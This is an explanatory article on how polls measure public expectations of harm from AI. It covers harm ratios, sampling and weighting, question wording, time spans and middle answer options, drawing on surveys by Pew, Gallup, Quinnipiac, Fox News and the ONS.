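# Public opinion on AI risk: measuring and reading the ratio of people who expect harm to those who do not

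## What the ratio compares

Pollsters have asked the public about artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade, and one of their standard questions is whether it will do more harm or more good. Journalists and campaigners often turn the answers into a harm ratio, which is the share of respondents who expect harm divided by the share who belong to a comparison group. The ratio's meaning is unclear unless whoever quotes it names that group.

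*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports a survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation. Between 17 and 23 February 2026, Pew asked them what impact AI would have on society over the next 20 years. The five answers ran from "very positive" to "very negative", with "equally positive and negative" in the middle, and respondents could also choose "not sure". Forty percent expected a negative impact (20% very negative and 20% somewhat negative), and 16% expected a positive one (4% very positive and 12% somewhat positive). Another 31% chose the middle answer, 13% were not sure, and fewer than 0.5% skipped the question.

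The 40% is the numerator. The denominator depends on which of three possible meanings we give to "people who do not expect harm."

| Comparison group | Share | Harm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists only | 16% | 40/16 = 2.5 |
| Optimists plus the middle answer | 47% | 40/47 = 0.85 |
| Everyone who did not answer "negative" | 60% | 40/60 = 0.67 |

Optimists are respondents who say that AI will do more good than harm, or that its effect will be mostly positive. A middle answer is a response option such as "equal amounts of harm and good". Someone who picks it holds the opinion that the two balance. Undecided respondents answer "don't know" or "not sure", or give no answer.

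The same interviews support both the headline that people who expect AI to harm society outnumber the optimists five to two and the headline that most Americans do not expect AI to harm society. Both are arithmetically correct, but "most do not" is weaker than it sounds. People who expect equal amounts of harm and good do expect harm, and the 13% who were not sure have not ruled it out. Someone could use the same ambiguity to overstate pessimism by adding those who expect equal harm and good to the numerator, which gives 71/16, or 4.4. That also stretches the answers, because Pew asked about the balance of effects and these people said it was even.

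For most purposes the optimists are the best comparison group, because the ratio then compares opposite opinions. Gottfried and colleagues interpret their own result this way, as more people predicting bad outcomes than good ones. However, this comparison leaves out 44% of the sample.

Some writers report the net difference instead of the ratio, which is the share expecting harm minus the share of optimists. In Pew's case, it is 40 − 16 = 24 percentage points. A poll in which 20% expected harm and 8% were optimists would have the same ratio of 2.5, but a net difference of 12 points and far more people in neither group.

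### How a poll arrives at its shares

A poll estimates what a population thinks from the answers of a small part of it, called the sample. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of being invited. Pew gets close to this by mailing letters to addresses chosen at random from a US Postal Service file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It invites the adult in each household who has the next birthday. People who accept join a standing panel, and Pew draws the sample for each survey from that panel.

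Pollsters who select people at random know each person's chance of being invited, but not their chance of answering. Of the panellists Pew approached in February, 87% responded. But only 12% of the people Pew originally contacted had answered its recruitment surveys, 74% of those it then invited had agreed to join, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplied together, the four figures give an overall response rate of about 3%. A US government brief, OPRE (2024), warns that low response rates can reintroduce the bias that random selection prevents.

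Pollsters try to correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily than others. Keeter's *Polling course overview* explains that people without a college degree answer polls less often than graduates do, so pollsters give their answers more weight. Suppose non-graduates make up 60% of adults but only 50% of a sample. Each non-graduate's answer then counts as 60/50, or 1.2, and each graduate's as 40/50, or 0.8. Pew matches its sample to the population on many traits, including age, education, race, internet use, religion, party and 2024 vote. The 40% and the 16% are both weighted shares. If people who dislike AI are more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it than others of the same age, education and party, weighting will not correct for that, because census tables don't record opinions of AI.

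Many polls don't select people at random. Instead, the pollster draws a sample from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards, and then weights it. This costs less than random selection but leaves much more error for the weighting to correct. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compares three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government data, on topics such as voting, health and employment. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. An error of 5.8 points in Pew's 16% of optimists would lower the harm ratio to 1.8 or raise it to 3.9, even if the 40% were exactly right.

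Opt-in samples are unreliable partly because some people answer insincerely. Keeter reports that when Pew asked one such sample whether they were licensed to drive a nuclear submarine, 12% of adults under 30 said yes. No official record exists of what people expect from AI, so nobody can check a harm ratio against a benchmark. The errors on voting and food stamps are the nearest guide to its accuracy.

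Most polls report their accuracy as a margin of error. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American professional association of pollsters, defines this as the range within which the answer would probably fall if the pollster had talked to everyone. Pollsters usually set the range to include the true figure 95 times in 100. Pew's margin for its full sample is 1.6 points either way, so its 40% represents a range of 38.4% to 41.6%. The margin applies to a single share, so the uncertainty of a ratio of two shares has to be calculated separately. It also applies only to probability samples. Pollsters who use opt-in panels sometimes print a "credibility interval" that looks the same, but AAPOR cautions that it rests on assumptions that may be hard to check.

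Weighting makes a poll less precise. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and the sampling method increase the variance of a poll's estimates (how much they would vary from one sample to the next). Pew's February sample included 127 people who had heard nothing at all about AI. Estimates for this group were only as precise as those from a simple random sample of 97 people, so the group's design effect was about 127/97, or 1.3.

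Even a correct margin of error covers only the chance variation from sampling. Statisticians can measure the other errors in election polls by comparing the polls with the results. The statistics blog post *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) describes a comparison of election polls from 1998 to 2014 in which total error was about twice what the pollsters had reported. It also includes a reader's objection that carefully designed probability samples tend to do better than very large samples of other kinds.

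### Why the answers on offer matter

Suppose someone thinks AI will improve medicine and damage the job market in roughly equal measure. Pew's list includes a middle answer for this person, but a two-way question offers only two opposed answers, such as more good or more harm. The same person must then pick a side or decline to answer. Picking a side adds them to one of the two shares that make up the ratio, even though their opinion hasn't changed.

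The order of the answers can also matter. Pew listed its five answers starting with "very positive" for some respondents and in reverse order for others, so that any tendency to pick the first answer would roughly cancel out.

Questions that ask people to agree or disagree are also prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Keeter gives an example from 1994. In one poll, 55% agreed that military strength is the best way to ensure peace. In another poll at the same time, only 36% chose that statement when the alternative was that good diplomacy is the best way. Acquiescence probably explains some of the 19-point difference, and offering an alternative may explain some too.

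Agree-or-disagree items in AI surveys can also create a more basic problem for the ratio by counting the same people on both sides. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% of Americans expected harmful unintended outcomes from the use of AI in science and technology, and 51.7% expected valuable ones. The two figures add up to 121%, so if everyone answered both items, at least a fifth of respondents expected both. Expecting both is reasonable, but dividing 69.5 by 51.7 does not give the ratio of people who expect harm to those who do not.

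The cleanest way to find out how much wording matters is a split-sample experiment, which randomly divides respondents into groups and gives each group a different version of a question. Because the division is random, a large gap between the groups' answers must come from the wording. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) tested three versions of a statement that careful management is required, one about AI, one about robots, and one about both. The differences were too small to distinguish from zero, and 82% agreed overall. Wording does not always matter, so a critic who blames it for a result needs some evidence that it did in that case.

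### Who asks, and since when

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of roughly 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies, the oldest from 2014. Governments were among the first to commission such surveys. The Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, covered robots and AI in 2017, and Zhang and Dafoe took their statement about careful management from it.

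Zhang and Dafoe, who worked at the University of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, ran one of the first broad academic surveys of public opinion on AI in the United States. The polling firm YouGov put their questions to 2,000 American adults in June 2018. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human does. Twenty-two percent thought it would be on balance bad for humanity, another 12% thought it would be extremely bad, possibly to the point of human extinction, and 26% thought it would be good. Dividing the 34% who expected harm by the 26% who thought it would be good gives a harm ratio of 1.3. Dividing by everyone else, the remaining 66%, gives 0.5.

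The ratio of 1.3 does not measure Americans' overall view of AI in 2018. In the same survey, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Zhang and Dafoe also cite a Northeastern University and Gallup poll, published that year, in which 77% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people work and live over the next ten years and 23% expected a negative one, a ratio of 0.3. Respondents evidently distinguished between machines that outperform people at nearly everything and AI over the next decade.

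Pollsters now ask this question regularly. Gallup has asked it with Bentley University every year since 2023, and Quinnipiac University's polling institute has asked a version since at least April 2025. News organisations commission polls, as do campaign groups with a position to defend. Universities run their own. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, for example, put a question much like Pew's to a panel in the summer of 2026.

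Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent US surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. The size of the gap varies. In 2026 surveys, the ratio of pessimists to optimists ranges from just under 1.4 to 4.3. The lowest ratio comes from a poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% good. The ratio is 1.6 in the March poll by Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 2.2 in the survey by Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 2.5 in Pew's, and 4.3 in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

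Sampling error cannot account for a spread that wide. If Pew's negative share stayed at 40%, its positive share would have to fall from 16% to about 9% to raise its ratio from 2.5 to Gallup's 4.3. That drop is roughly four times Pew's margin of error. A change in opinion during the year does not obviously explain the spread either, since Annenberg found 39% negative and 18% positive in June and July, almost the same as Pew's figures from February. But the pollsters asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, Annenberg about the United States over ten years, and Pew about society over twenty.

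## Choosing the question: which harm, to whom, and by when

Pew's ratio of 2.5 and Gallup's 4.3 are hard to compare because the two polls differed in several ways. The effect of a question's subject is easier to see when one pollster asks the same people about several subjects in the same words. Fox News (2026) did this between 17 and 20 April 2026, asking 1,001 registered voters whether AI mostly helps, mostly hurts or doesn't make much difference for six things, listed in random order. The harm ratios below divide "mostly hurts" by "mostly helps".

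| Area | Mostly hurts | Mostly helps | Not much difference | Harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's privacy | 63% | 13% | 23% | 4.8 |
| Job creation in the United States | 56% | 21% | 21% | 2.7 |
| The nation's economy | 42% | 27% | 30% | 1.6 |
| People's daily lives | 38% | 33% | 28% | 1.2 |
| Your life | 30% | 26% | 43% | 1.2 |
| US competitiveness with other countries | 32% | 38% | 29% | 0.8 |

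The rows differ only in subject, yet the ratio falls from 4.8 to 0.8. Balara reported in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) that competitiveness was the only area where more voters saw help than harm. Each share has a margin of error of 3 points, so the gaps for people's daily lives (5 points) and voters' own lives (4 points) could be due to chance. The 6-point lead for help on competitiveness is only slightly more reliable. The 50-point gap on privacy is far too large to be due to chance.

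A two-way question also produces different ratios for different areas of life. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more harm than good in three areas. For education, 64% expected more harm and 27% more good, a ratio of 2.4. The ratio was 1.6 for day-to-day life and 1.0 for health care, where the public split 45% to 43%. Anyone who cites the poll as showing that "Americans expect AI to do more harm than good" needs to specify which area they mean.

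### Jobs, and other outcomes with little upside

Questions about jobs produce some of the highest ratios. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. Another 6% expected more jobs, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The ratio is therefore 13, three times the 4.3 from Gallup's general question about harm and good. Respondents could also answer that AI would have no effect, and 19% did when Gallup first asked the question in 2023, according to Bentley-Gallup's *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs*.

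In March 2026, Quinnipiac and Fox News also asked about jobs. Fox News asked again in April, and Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June.

| Poll | Time span | Fewer jobs, or "hurts" | More jobs, or "helps" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | 20 years | 71% | 5% | 14 |
| Gallup, 2026 | 10 years | 79% | 6% | 13 |
| Quinnipiac University, March | None | 70% | 7% | 10 |
| Fox News, March | 5 years | 59% | 7% | 8.4 |
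| Fox News, April | None | 56% | 21% | 2.7 |

The two Fox polls came less than a month apart, and both sampled registered voters. The pessimists' share hardly differs between them, but the optimists' share is three times as large in April. In March the question was whether AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates over the next five years, and in April it was whether AI helps or hurts "job creation". Many of the extra optimists probably believe that AI creates some jobs, but not that it creates more than it destroys. When only 7% are optimists, as in March, a modest change in wording can cut the ratio of pessimists to optimists by two thirds.

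Expecting fewer jobs is also different from expecting AI to do more harm than good. In Gallup's survey, 79% expected fewer jobs but only 39% said that AI does more harm than good, so at least 40% of the sample expected job losses but did not say AI was harmful on balance. Some may think gains elsewhere make up for the losses, and some may not mind having less work. Anyone who presents the 13 as a ratio of people who expect harm to people who do not is assuming that everyone who expects fewer jobs also expects AI to be harmful on balance.

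Opinion on personal data is more lopsided still. In its February survey, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the increased use of AI would make people's personal information more or less secure. Seventy-one percent answered "less secure" and 3% "more secure", a ratio of 24. The same sample gave a ratio of 2.5 for AI's impact on society. It is hard to think of how AI would make one's data safer, so few people choose that answer, and dividing by a very small share gives a very large number. The ratio of 24 shows that almost nobody expects an improvement, but it doesn't measure how bad people think the damage will be.

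People seem to have a general level of worry about AI, and a general question is a reasonable way to measure it. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study for the website Clearer Thinking in which 403 people in the United States rated their concern about 16 possible harms, from deepfakes to job losses to weaponised drones. People who worried more about one harm tended to worry more about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. The other half depends on the particular harm, so a claim about jobs or privacy has to be based on a question about that harm.

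General questions also let respondents decide what "AI" means. When Pew Research Center asked what type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. Two people who both choose "somewhat negative" may therefore have different things in mind.

### Harm to society and harm to oneself

Right after its question about society, Pew asked the same people what impact AI would have on "you, personally" over the next 20 years, with the same answer options.

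| Impact over the next 20 years | Negative | Positive | Equally positive and negative | Not sure | Harm ratio (optimists) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On society | 40% | 16% | 31% | 13% | 2.5 |
| On you, personally | 31% | 23% | 27% | 19% | 1.3 |

The ratio nearly halves when the question asks about harm to the respondent instead of harm to society. Gottfried and colleagues report that 48% of adults under 30 expected a negative impact on society and 37% expected one on themselves. Among those aged 50 and over, the shares were 37% and 28%. Young adults were more pessimistic about both, but the gap between society and self was about ten points in each group.

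The Clearer Thinking study compared each participant's answers to the two questions, and nearly all of those whose answers differed were more concerned about society than about themselves. Travis M. reports that 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives, 54% were equally concerned about both, and only 2.4%, or about ten of the 403 participants, were more concerned for themselves. These percentages are not directly comparable with Pew's, because the participants came from an online recruitment platform and rated how concerned they were, not what they expected to happen.

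Much of the gap could exist even if every respondent were accurate, so it doesn't by itself show that people are deceiving themselves when they expect the harm to fall on someone else. Suppose AI eliminates one job in ten. All workers would be right to expect fewer jobs, and nine in ten would be right to expect to keep their own. Worry works in a similar way. People who fear for their own jobs also have a reason to be concerned about society, since they are part of it, but people may fear for others' jobs without having any reason to fear for their own. That alone would make the group most concerned for themselves very small.

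More Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities than worry about their own jobs. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 70% of adults expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of employed Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, while 69% were not. Fox News found almost the same split in March, with 31% of employed voters worried about losing their job within five years and 69% unconcerned. Workers' views of their own jobs are compatible with the wider expectation of fewer opportunities as long as fewer than about a third of jobs are at risk.

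Optimism about oneself probably plays a part too. In a poll for *The Economist*, conducted from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 41% of Americans expected AI's effects on the economy to be negative and 17% positive, a ratio of 2.4. When asked about AI's effects on themselves, 35% expected negative effects and 37% positive, a ratio of 0.9. YouGov notes that Americans tend to be more positive about their own lives than about other people's on many topics. Direct experience may also contribute. Half of adults use chatbots, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of all adults thought chatbots helped their own productivity, while 5% thought they hurt it.

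The Fox table contains an exception, with a ratio of 1.2 both for "people's daily lives" and for "your life". A pollster therefore cannot assume that every question about other people will give a higher ratio than a question about oneself. Fewer voters chose "hurts" for their own lives than for other people's (30% against 38%), but fewer also chose "helps" (26% against 33%), and more chose "not much difference". Perhaps voters think of elections, wages and the news when asked about "society" and "the economy", but of something closer to their own lives when asked about "people's daily lives".

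### The time span

Fox News's April questions were in the present tense and specified no time span. In January, Fox asked voters whether AI had so far mostly helped them personally, mostly harmed them, or not made much difference. Twenty-six percent said it had helped them, 20% said it had harmed them, and 53% saw no difference, which gives a harm-to-help ratio of 0.8. The ratio was 1.2 for the present-tense question in April and 1.3 for Pew's question about the next 20 years.

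Across the three questions, the share reporting or expecting a benefit stays between 23% and 26%, while the share reporting or expecting harm is 20% for the past, 30% for the present and 31% for the future. This is consistent with people having experienced little harm from AI so far and expecting more later. However, the evidence is weak because the surveys differed in other ways. Opinion may have worsened between January and April, and in April the voters heard "your life" in a list that also included privacy and jobs, which could have reminded them of things to dislike. Pew also surveyed all adults, not just registered voters, and offered different answer options. A split-sample experiment that varied only the time span could show whether it explains the difference.

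Answers are hard to interpret when the question gives no time span. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "will" do more harm than good in respondents' day-to-day lives, and one person may have been thinking of next year and another of 2050. Very long spans also have drawbacks. The 19% who were unsure about AI's personal impact over 20 years had good reason to be, and the question doesn't suit an 85-year-old, who is unlikely to live that long.

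### Questions that are not about expecting harm

Many figures that people cite as evidence that the public expects harm come from questions about something else. Four of them are common.

Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned or more excited. The AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults in late September 2026 about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results, and *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) adds the share who chose the middle answer. In a poll that ended on 3 March, NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters one question about their feelings towards AI and another about its risks and benefits.

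| Subject of the question | Negative answer | Positive answer | In between | First share ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about AI's growing use (Pew Research Center) | 52% more concerned | 9% more excited | 37% equally | 5.8 |
| Pace of development (Labow) | 64% too fast | 8% too slow | 27% about right | 8.0 |
| Feelings towards AI (NBC News) | 46% negative | 26% positive | 27% neutral | 1.8 |
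| Risks and benefits (NBC News) | 57% risks outweigh | 34% benefits outweigh | 2% a little of both | 1.7 |

None of the numbers in the last column is a harm ratio.

People can be concerned about something they don't expect, such as a fire they insure their house against. They can also be both concerned and excited. When Quinnipiac University asked about the two separately, 80% were at least somewhat concerned about AI and 35% at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both. Answers about concern and answers about harm also change differently over time. The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In the same three years, the share in Pew Research Center's surveys who were more concerned than excited was 52%, 50% and 52%. Anyone using Pew's question in place of Gallup's would have missed most of the fall and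 the recovery.

Someone who expects AI to do a great deal of good can still think it is advancing too fast, for example because they want governments, schools and employers to have more time to prepare. In Pew's February survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly but only 40% expected it to have a negative impact on society, so at least 23% of adults thought it was too fast without expecting a negative impact. The ratio of "too fast" to "too slow" is also nearly meaningless, because so few people choose "too slow". The AP-NORC, Pew and YouGov polls found almost the same share saying "too fast" (64%, 63% and 65%), but the shares saying "too slow" were 8%, 2% and 1%, which gives ratios of 8, 32 and 65. Quinnipiac found that 51% thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, which doesn't imply that they object to the pace.

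Favourable and unfavourable views are attitudes to AI as it is now. NBC asked voters to rate AI in a list that included Donald Trump, Pope Leo and Iran. A voter might rate it negatively because they dislike the companies that make it, or because a chatbot answered when they phoned the bank, and have no view about its long-term effects. The results also depend on which answers are offered. In April, Fox News offered no neutral answer, and 54% of respondents were unfavourable and 43% favourable, a ratio of 1.3 compared with NBC's 1.8.

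Of the four, NBC's question about risks and benefits comes closest to asking whether AI will do more harm than good. But a risk is a harm that may never happen. Someone who thinks AI will probably turn out well, with a small chance of disaster, could reasonably answer that the risks outweigh the benefits, but would still answer Pew's question about society optimistically. The Washington Times (2026) lost this distinction when it reported that a majority of voters believed the "costs" of AI outweigh the benefits, because a cost is a harm that actually happens.

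Readers can usually spot a mistaken substitution like this by comparing the verb and noun in a headline with those in the question. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) is about the 55% in Quinnipiac's poll who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac asked respondents to weigh harm against good, not to say whether harm was likely, and some of the 34% who expected more good may well think it likely that AI will harm them in some way. The article itself reports the finding correctly below the headline.

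We can also test the substitution on the opposite answer. In Pew's February sample, 16% expected AI to have a positive impact on society, but only 2% answered "too slowly". If "too quickly" meant "I expect harm", then "too slowly" should mean "I expect good", and the two percentages should be similar.

### A checklist for the question

Anyone writing a question, or judging a ratio that someone else has quoted, should be able to answer the following from the exact wording.

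1. What outcome does the question name? A ratio about jobs or privacy supports a claim about jobs or privacy. If the question is only about AI's "impact", the claim has to be equally general. It is also worth asking whether the outcome has a realistic upside, because if it hasn't, the ratio will be high whatever people think of AI as a whole.

2. Who is affected? Society, the economy, "people" and "you, personally" are different subjects, and Pew's ratio fell from 2.5 to 1.3 between the first and the last of these. "Americans expect AI to harm them" needs a question about the respondents' own lives.

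3. Over what time span? "So far", "now", "over the next ten years" and "over the next 20 years" can all give different answers. If the question had no time span, whoever quotes it should not add one.

4. Did respondents predict the harm, or only regard it as possible? "Will" calls for a prediction. "Could", "risk" and "concerned" let in people who think the harm unlikely but serious. This matters most for questions about human extinction, where even a small chance is enough to worry someone who expects nothing of the kind.

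## Whether to offer a middle answer

Gallup and Quinnipiac University both asked Americans in 2026 whether AI does more harm or more good, and one poll's ratio of harm to good is nearly three times the other's. Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 adults between 4 and 11 May and let them answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Quinnipiac University, in a poll published on 30 September, asked whether AI would do more harm than good or more good than harm in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle option.

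| | Gallup, May 2026 | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 39% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 9% | 34% |
| Equal amounts | 52% | Not offered |
| No opinion | None reported | 13% |
| Harm ratio (optimists) | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Net difference | 30 points | 19 points |

Gallup's ratio is far higher than Quinnipiac's because its share of optimists is about three quarters smaller, while its share of pessimists is only about a quarter smaller. Readers would therefore think Gallup had found the gloomier public if they compared only the ratios, but Quinnipiac if they compared only the shares expecting harm.

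### Where the 52% would go

Suppose Gallup had dropped the middle answer and got exactly Quinnipiac's figures. The 52% who gave the middle answer would have had to split into 14 points for more harm (39 + 14 = 53), 25 for more good (9 + 25 = 34) and 13 for no opinion. Of those in this group who picked a side, almost two thirds would have picked more good.

The ratio would have fallen considerably even without that tilt towards optimism. If H and G are the shares expecting more harm and more good, and removing the middle answer adds x points to H and y points to G, the ratio changes from H/G to (H + x)/(G + y). It falls whenever x/y is smaller than H/G. With Gallup's figures, it falls unless the pessimists gain at least 4.3 people for every one the optimists gain.

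| How Gallup's 52 points divide | More harm | More good | No opinion | Harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stay in the middle | 39% | 9% | 0% | 4.3 |
| In proportion to the two existing sides | 81% | 19% | 0% | 4.3 |
| Evenly | 65% | 35% | 0% | 1.9 |
| As Quinnipiac's figures would require | 53% | 34% | 13% | 1.6 |

If people who see harm and good as equal had to choose a side, the natural guess is that they would split evenly. That would lower the ratio from 4.3 to 1.9 although nobody had changed their mind. The net difference would stay at 30 points, because each side would gain 26. The net difference is therefore safer to compare when only one of two polls has a middle answer, but the middle answer can still affect it, since it differs by 11 points between Gallup and Quinnipiac.

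### Why the two polls are not a clean test

Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about day-to-day life, and people tend to be more hopeful about their own lives than about society. In Pew's February survey, the ratio was 2.5 for society and 1.3 for the respondent personally. If Gallup's ratio of 4.3 were reduced in the same proportion, it would be about 2.3, and the middle answer would not explain most of the gap between the two polls.

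The two organisations also reach people differently. The Quinnipiac University Poll has live interviewers phone randomly generated numbers, whereas Gallup ran at least the 2024 round of its survey on the web, according to Bentley-Gallup (2024). Web respondents see the middle answer next to the other two, while phone respondents who think the effects are equal have to say so unprompted. Quinnipiac publishes only one category for people who don't pick a side, so its 13% may include some who would have chosen "equal amounts". The four months between the polls probably matter less, because Quinnipiac University had found much the same in March (55% more harm, 34% more good).

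Another American poll from 2026 asked about society, as Gallup did. ABC News reported that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. That leaves 1% for everyone else, so either there was no middle answer or hardly anyone took it. The ratio is 1.4, compared with Gallup's 4.3. Gallup's figures would match these if the 52 points were split into 18 for harm, 33 for good and 1 for neither. "Bad for society" and "more harm than good" are not identical, but they are similar enough that the difference in subject is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Gallup and Quinnipiac.

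### The same people, asked both ways

An older poll is closer to a real test, because the same people answered both kinds of question in one interview. Monmouth University Poll (2023) reports phone interviews with 805 US adults in late January 2023. Interviewers asked what effect AI would have on society as a whole, and the answers they read out included "about equal amounts of harm and good". They next asked whether machines that can think for themselves would help or hurt jobs and the economy, and then whether such machines would help or hurt people's quality of life. These two questions offered no middle answer, but interviewers recorded "depends" when someone volunteered it.

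| Monmouth, January 2023 | Harm or hurt | Good or help | In between | Don't know | Harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 41% | 9% | 46% (offered) | 3% | 4.6 |
| Quality of life | 56% | 34% | 6% (volunteered) | 4% | 1.6 |
| Jobs and the economy | 73% | 19% | 5% (volunteered) | 4% | 3.8 |

Nearly half of Monmouth's sample chose a middle answer when the question offered one, and about one in twenty volunteered one when it didn't. The question about society offered a middle answer and the question about quality of life did not. Pessimists were 15 points higher on the second question and optimists 25 points higher. Gallup and Quinnipiac differ by almost the same amounts, 14 and 25 points. Monmouth also asked both questions in 2015, when the ratio of pessimists to optimists was 3.8 with the middle answer and 1.5 without it.

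This still isn't an experiment, because the questions also differ in subject, and people may find it easier to imagine a machine helping with quality of life than with society. The bottom row also shows that a two-way question does not guarantee a low ratio. When most people expect a bad outcome, as they do for jobs, few give the optimistic answer even if they have to choose.

Earlier answers to Monmouth's question about society show another way the middle answer can affect a ratio. In 1987 the firm Cambridge Reports asked the same question and found that 39% expected more harm, 20% more good and 29% equal amounts. The Monmouth University Poll describes the public of 2023 as more pessimistic than the public of a generation earlier, although the share expecting more harm had risen by only two points. The ratio rose from about 2 to 4.6 mainly because the share expecting more good had fallen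 by more than half, while the share giving the middle answer had grown to 46%.

### "Twice as many" in the United Kingdom

Questions about risks and benefits have the same problem. In 2023 the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's official statistics agency, asked adults in Great Britain to weigh the two. ONS (2023) reports that 28% thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought it had more benefits than risks, 43% thought the two were equal and 16% didn't know. In its main points, the agency wrote that twice as many adults saw greater risks as saw greater benefits, and it included the 43% in the same sentence but not the 16%.

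Dreksler and colleagues use these figures to warn people who read about polls second-hand. Someone who hears only about the 28% may conclude that few people are pessimistic about AI, while someone who also hears about the 14% will conclude that there are twice as many pessimists as optimists. Neither will know that the largest group thought risks and benefits were equal. The two-to-one ratio is correct, but it describes only those two groups, which make up 42% of the sample. It is also not a harm ratio, since the question is about risks.

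The agency asked again in June 2026, this time with 3,510 respondents. ONS (2026) reports 38% for more risks, 13% for more benefits, 43% for equal and 5% for "don't know". The ratio had risen from 2.0 to 2.9, while the middle group had stayed at 43%. Most of the change in the ratio came from a 10-point rise in the share who saw more risks. The share answering "don't know" fell by 11 points, but the two surveys had different samples, so we can't tell whether the same people account for both changes.

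The Lowy Institute asked Australians a two-way version of this question in *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2024). Of those polled, 52% thought the potential risks to society outweighed the benefits, 45% thought the reverse, and 3% said neither or didn't know. The ratio is 1.2, well below either British figure. Australians may simply be more optimistic than the British, but one would also expect a lower ratio without a middle answer.

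### What happened in experiments

Survey researchers have run split-sample experiments on middle answers since the 1940s, though on subjects other than AI. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) review them in *Middle alternatives revisited*.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran the best-known experiments on middle answers and published their results in 1980 and 1981. In one experiment, interviewers asked half of the respondents whether the United States gave "too much", "too little" or "the right amount" of foreign aid, and offered the other half only "too much" and "too little". In others, the middle answer was to keep marijuana laws as they were, or to call oneself "middle of the road" instead of left or right. If respondents who weren't offered the middle answer gave it anyway, the interviewer recorded it.

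More people chose the middle answer when interviewers offered it, but Schuman and Presser found little sign that this changed the balance between the two sides, which is what matters for a harm ratio. The middle answer seemed to draw people from both sides in proportion to their size. Stephen Ayidiya and McKee McClendon repeated the experiments by post in 1990, with similar results. However, Kalton, Roberts and Holt (1980), in *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions*, ran six experiments of this kind, and George Bishop published more in 1987. Both sets of experiments found that the middle answer altered the balance slightly, though not always in the same direction.

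If opinion on AI behaved like opinion on foreign aid in Schuman and Presser's experiments, removing Gallup's middle answer would leave the ratio near 4.3. With 13% giving no opinion, as in Quinnipiac's poll, the other 87% would divide into 71% answering harm and 16% answering good. The two-way polls on AI's general effect found much lower ratios of 1.2 in Australia, 1.4 in the poll reported by ABC News and 1.6 in Quinnipiac's.

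The experiments and the AI polls disagree. The experiments isolate the effect of the middle answer but concern other subjects, while the AI polls differ from one another in more than whether they offer a middle answer. The AI polls seem the better guide because they all point in the same direction and there is a plausible reason why AI would be different. When no middle answer is offered, the people who would have chosen it split in the same proportion as everyone else if they lean the same way but prefer not to say so. They split more evenly if they are truly balanced. These two possibilities lead to very different ratios when pessimists outnumber optimists four to one, but to the same ratio when the public is equally divided.

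When people with mixed feelings have to choose, research does not predict that they will split evenly. *Coping with Ambivalence* (Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar, 2002) reports six studies of consumer judgments with and without a neutral option. Without one, respondents favoured whichever option was better on the more important attribute and became more averse to risk. Rocklage and Fazio analysed 7,700 expressions of attitude towards nearly 50 things and found that when someone's positive and negative views conflict, the more emotional view usually prevails.

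In most of the comparisons above, optimists gain more than pessimists when there is no middle answer, although risk aversion should push undecided people towards "more harm". Emotion should do the same if people feel more strongly about the dangers of AI than about its uses. Monmouth's question about jobs is the exception to this pattern. One explanation is that people with strong fears choose "more harm" even when there is a middle answer, so those who choose the middle are less frightened. Another is that usefulness may be the most important attribute of AI in people's daily lives. Neither explanation has much direct evidence, and choosing between consumer products may be a poor model for judging a technology's effect on society.

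### Arguments for and against offering one

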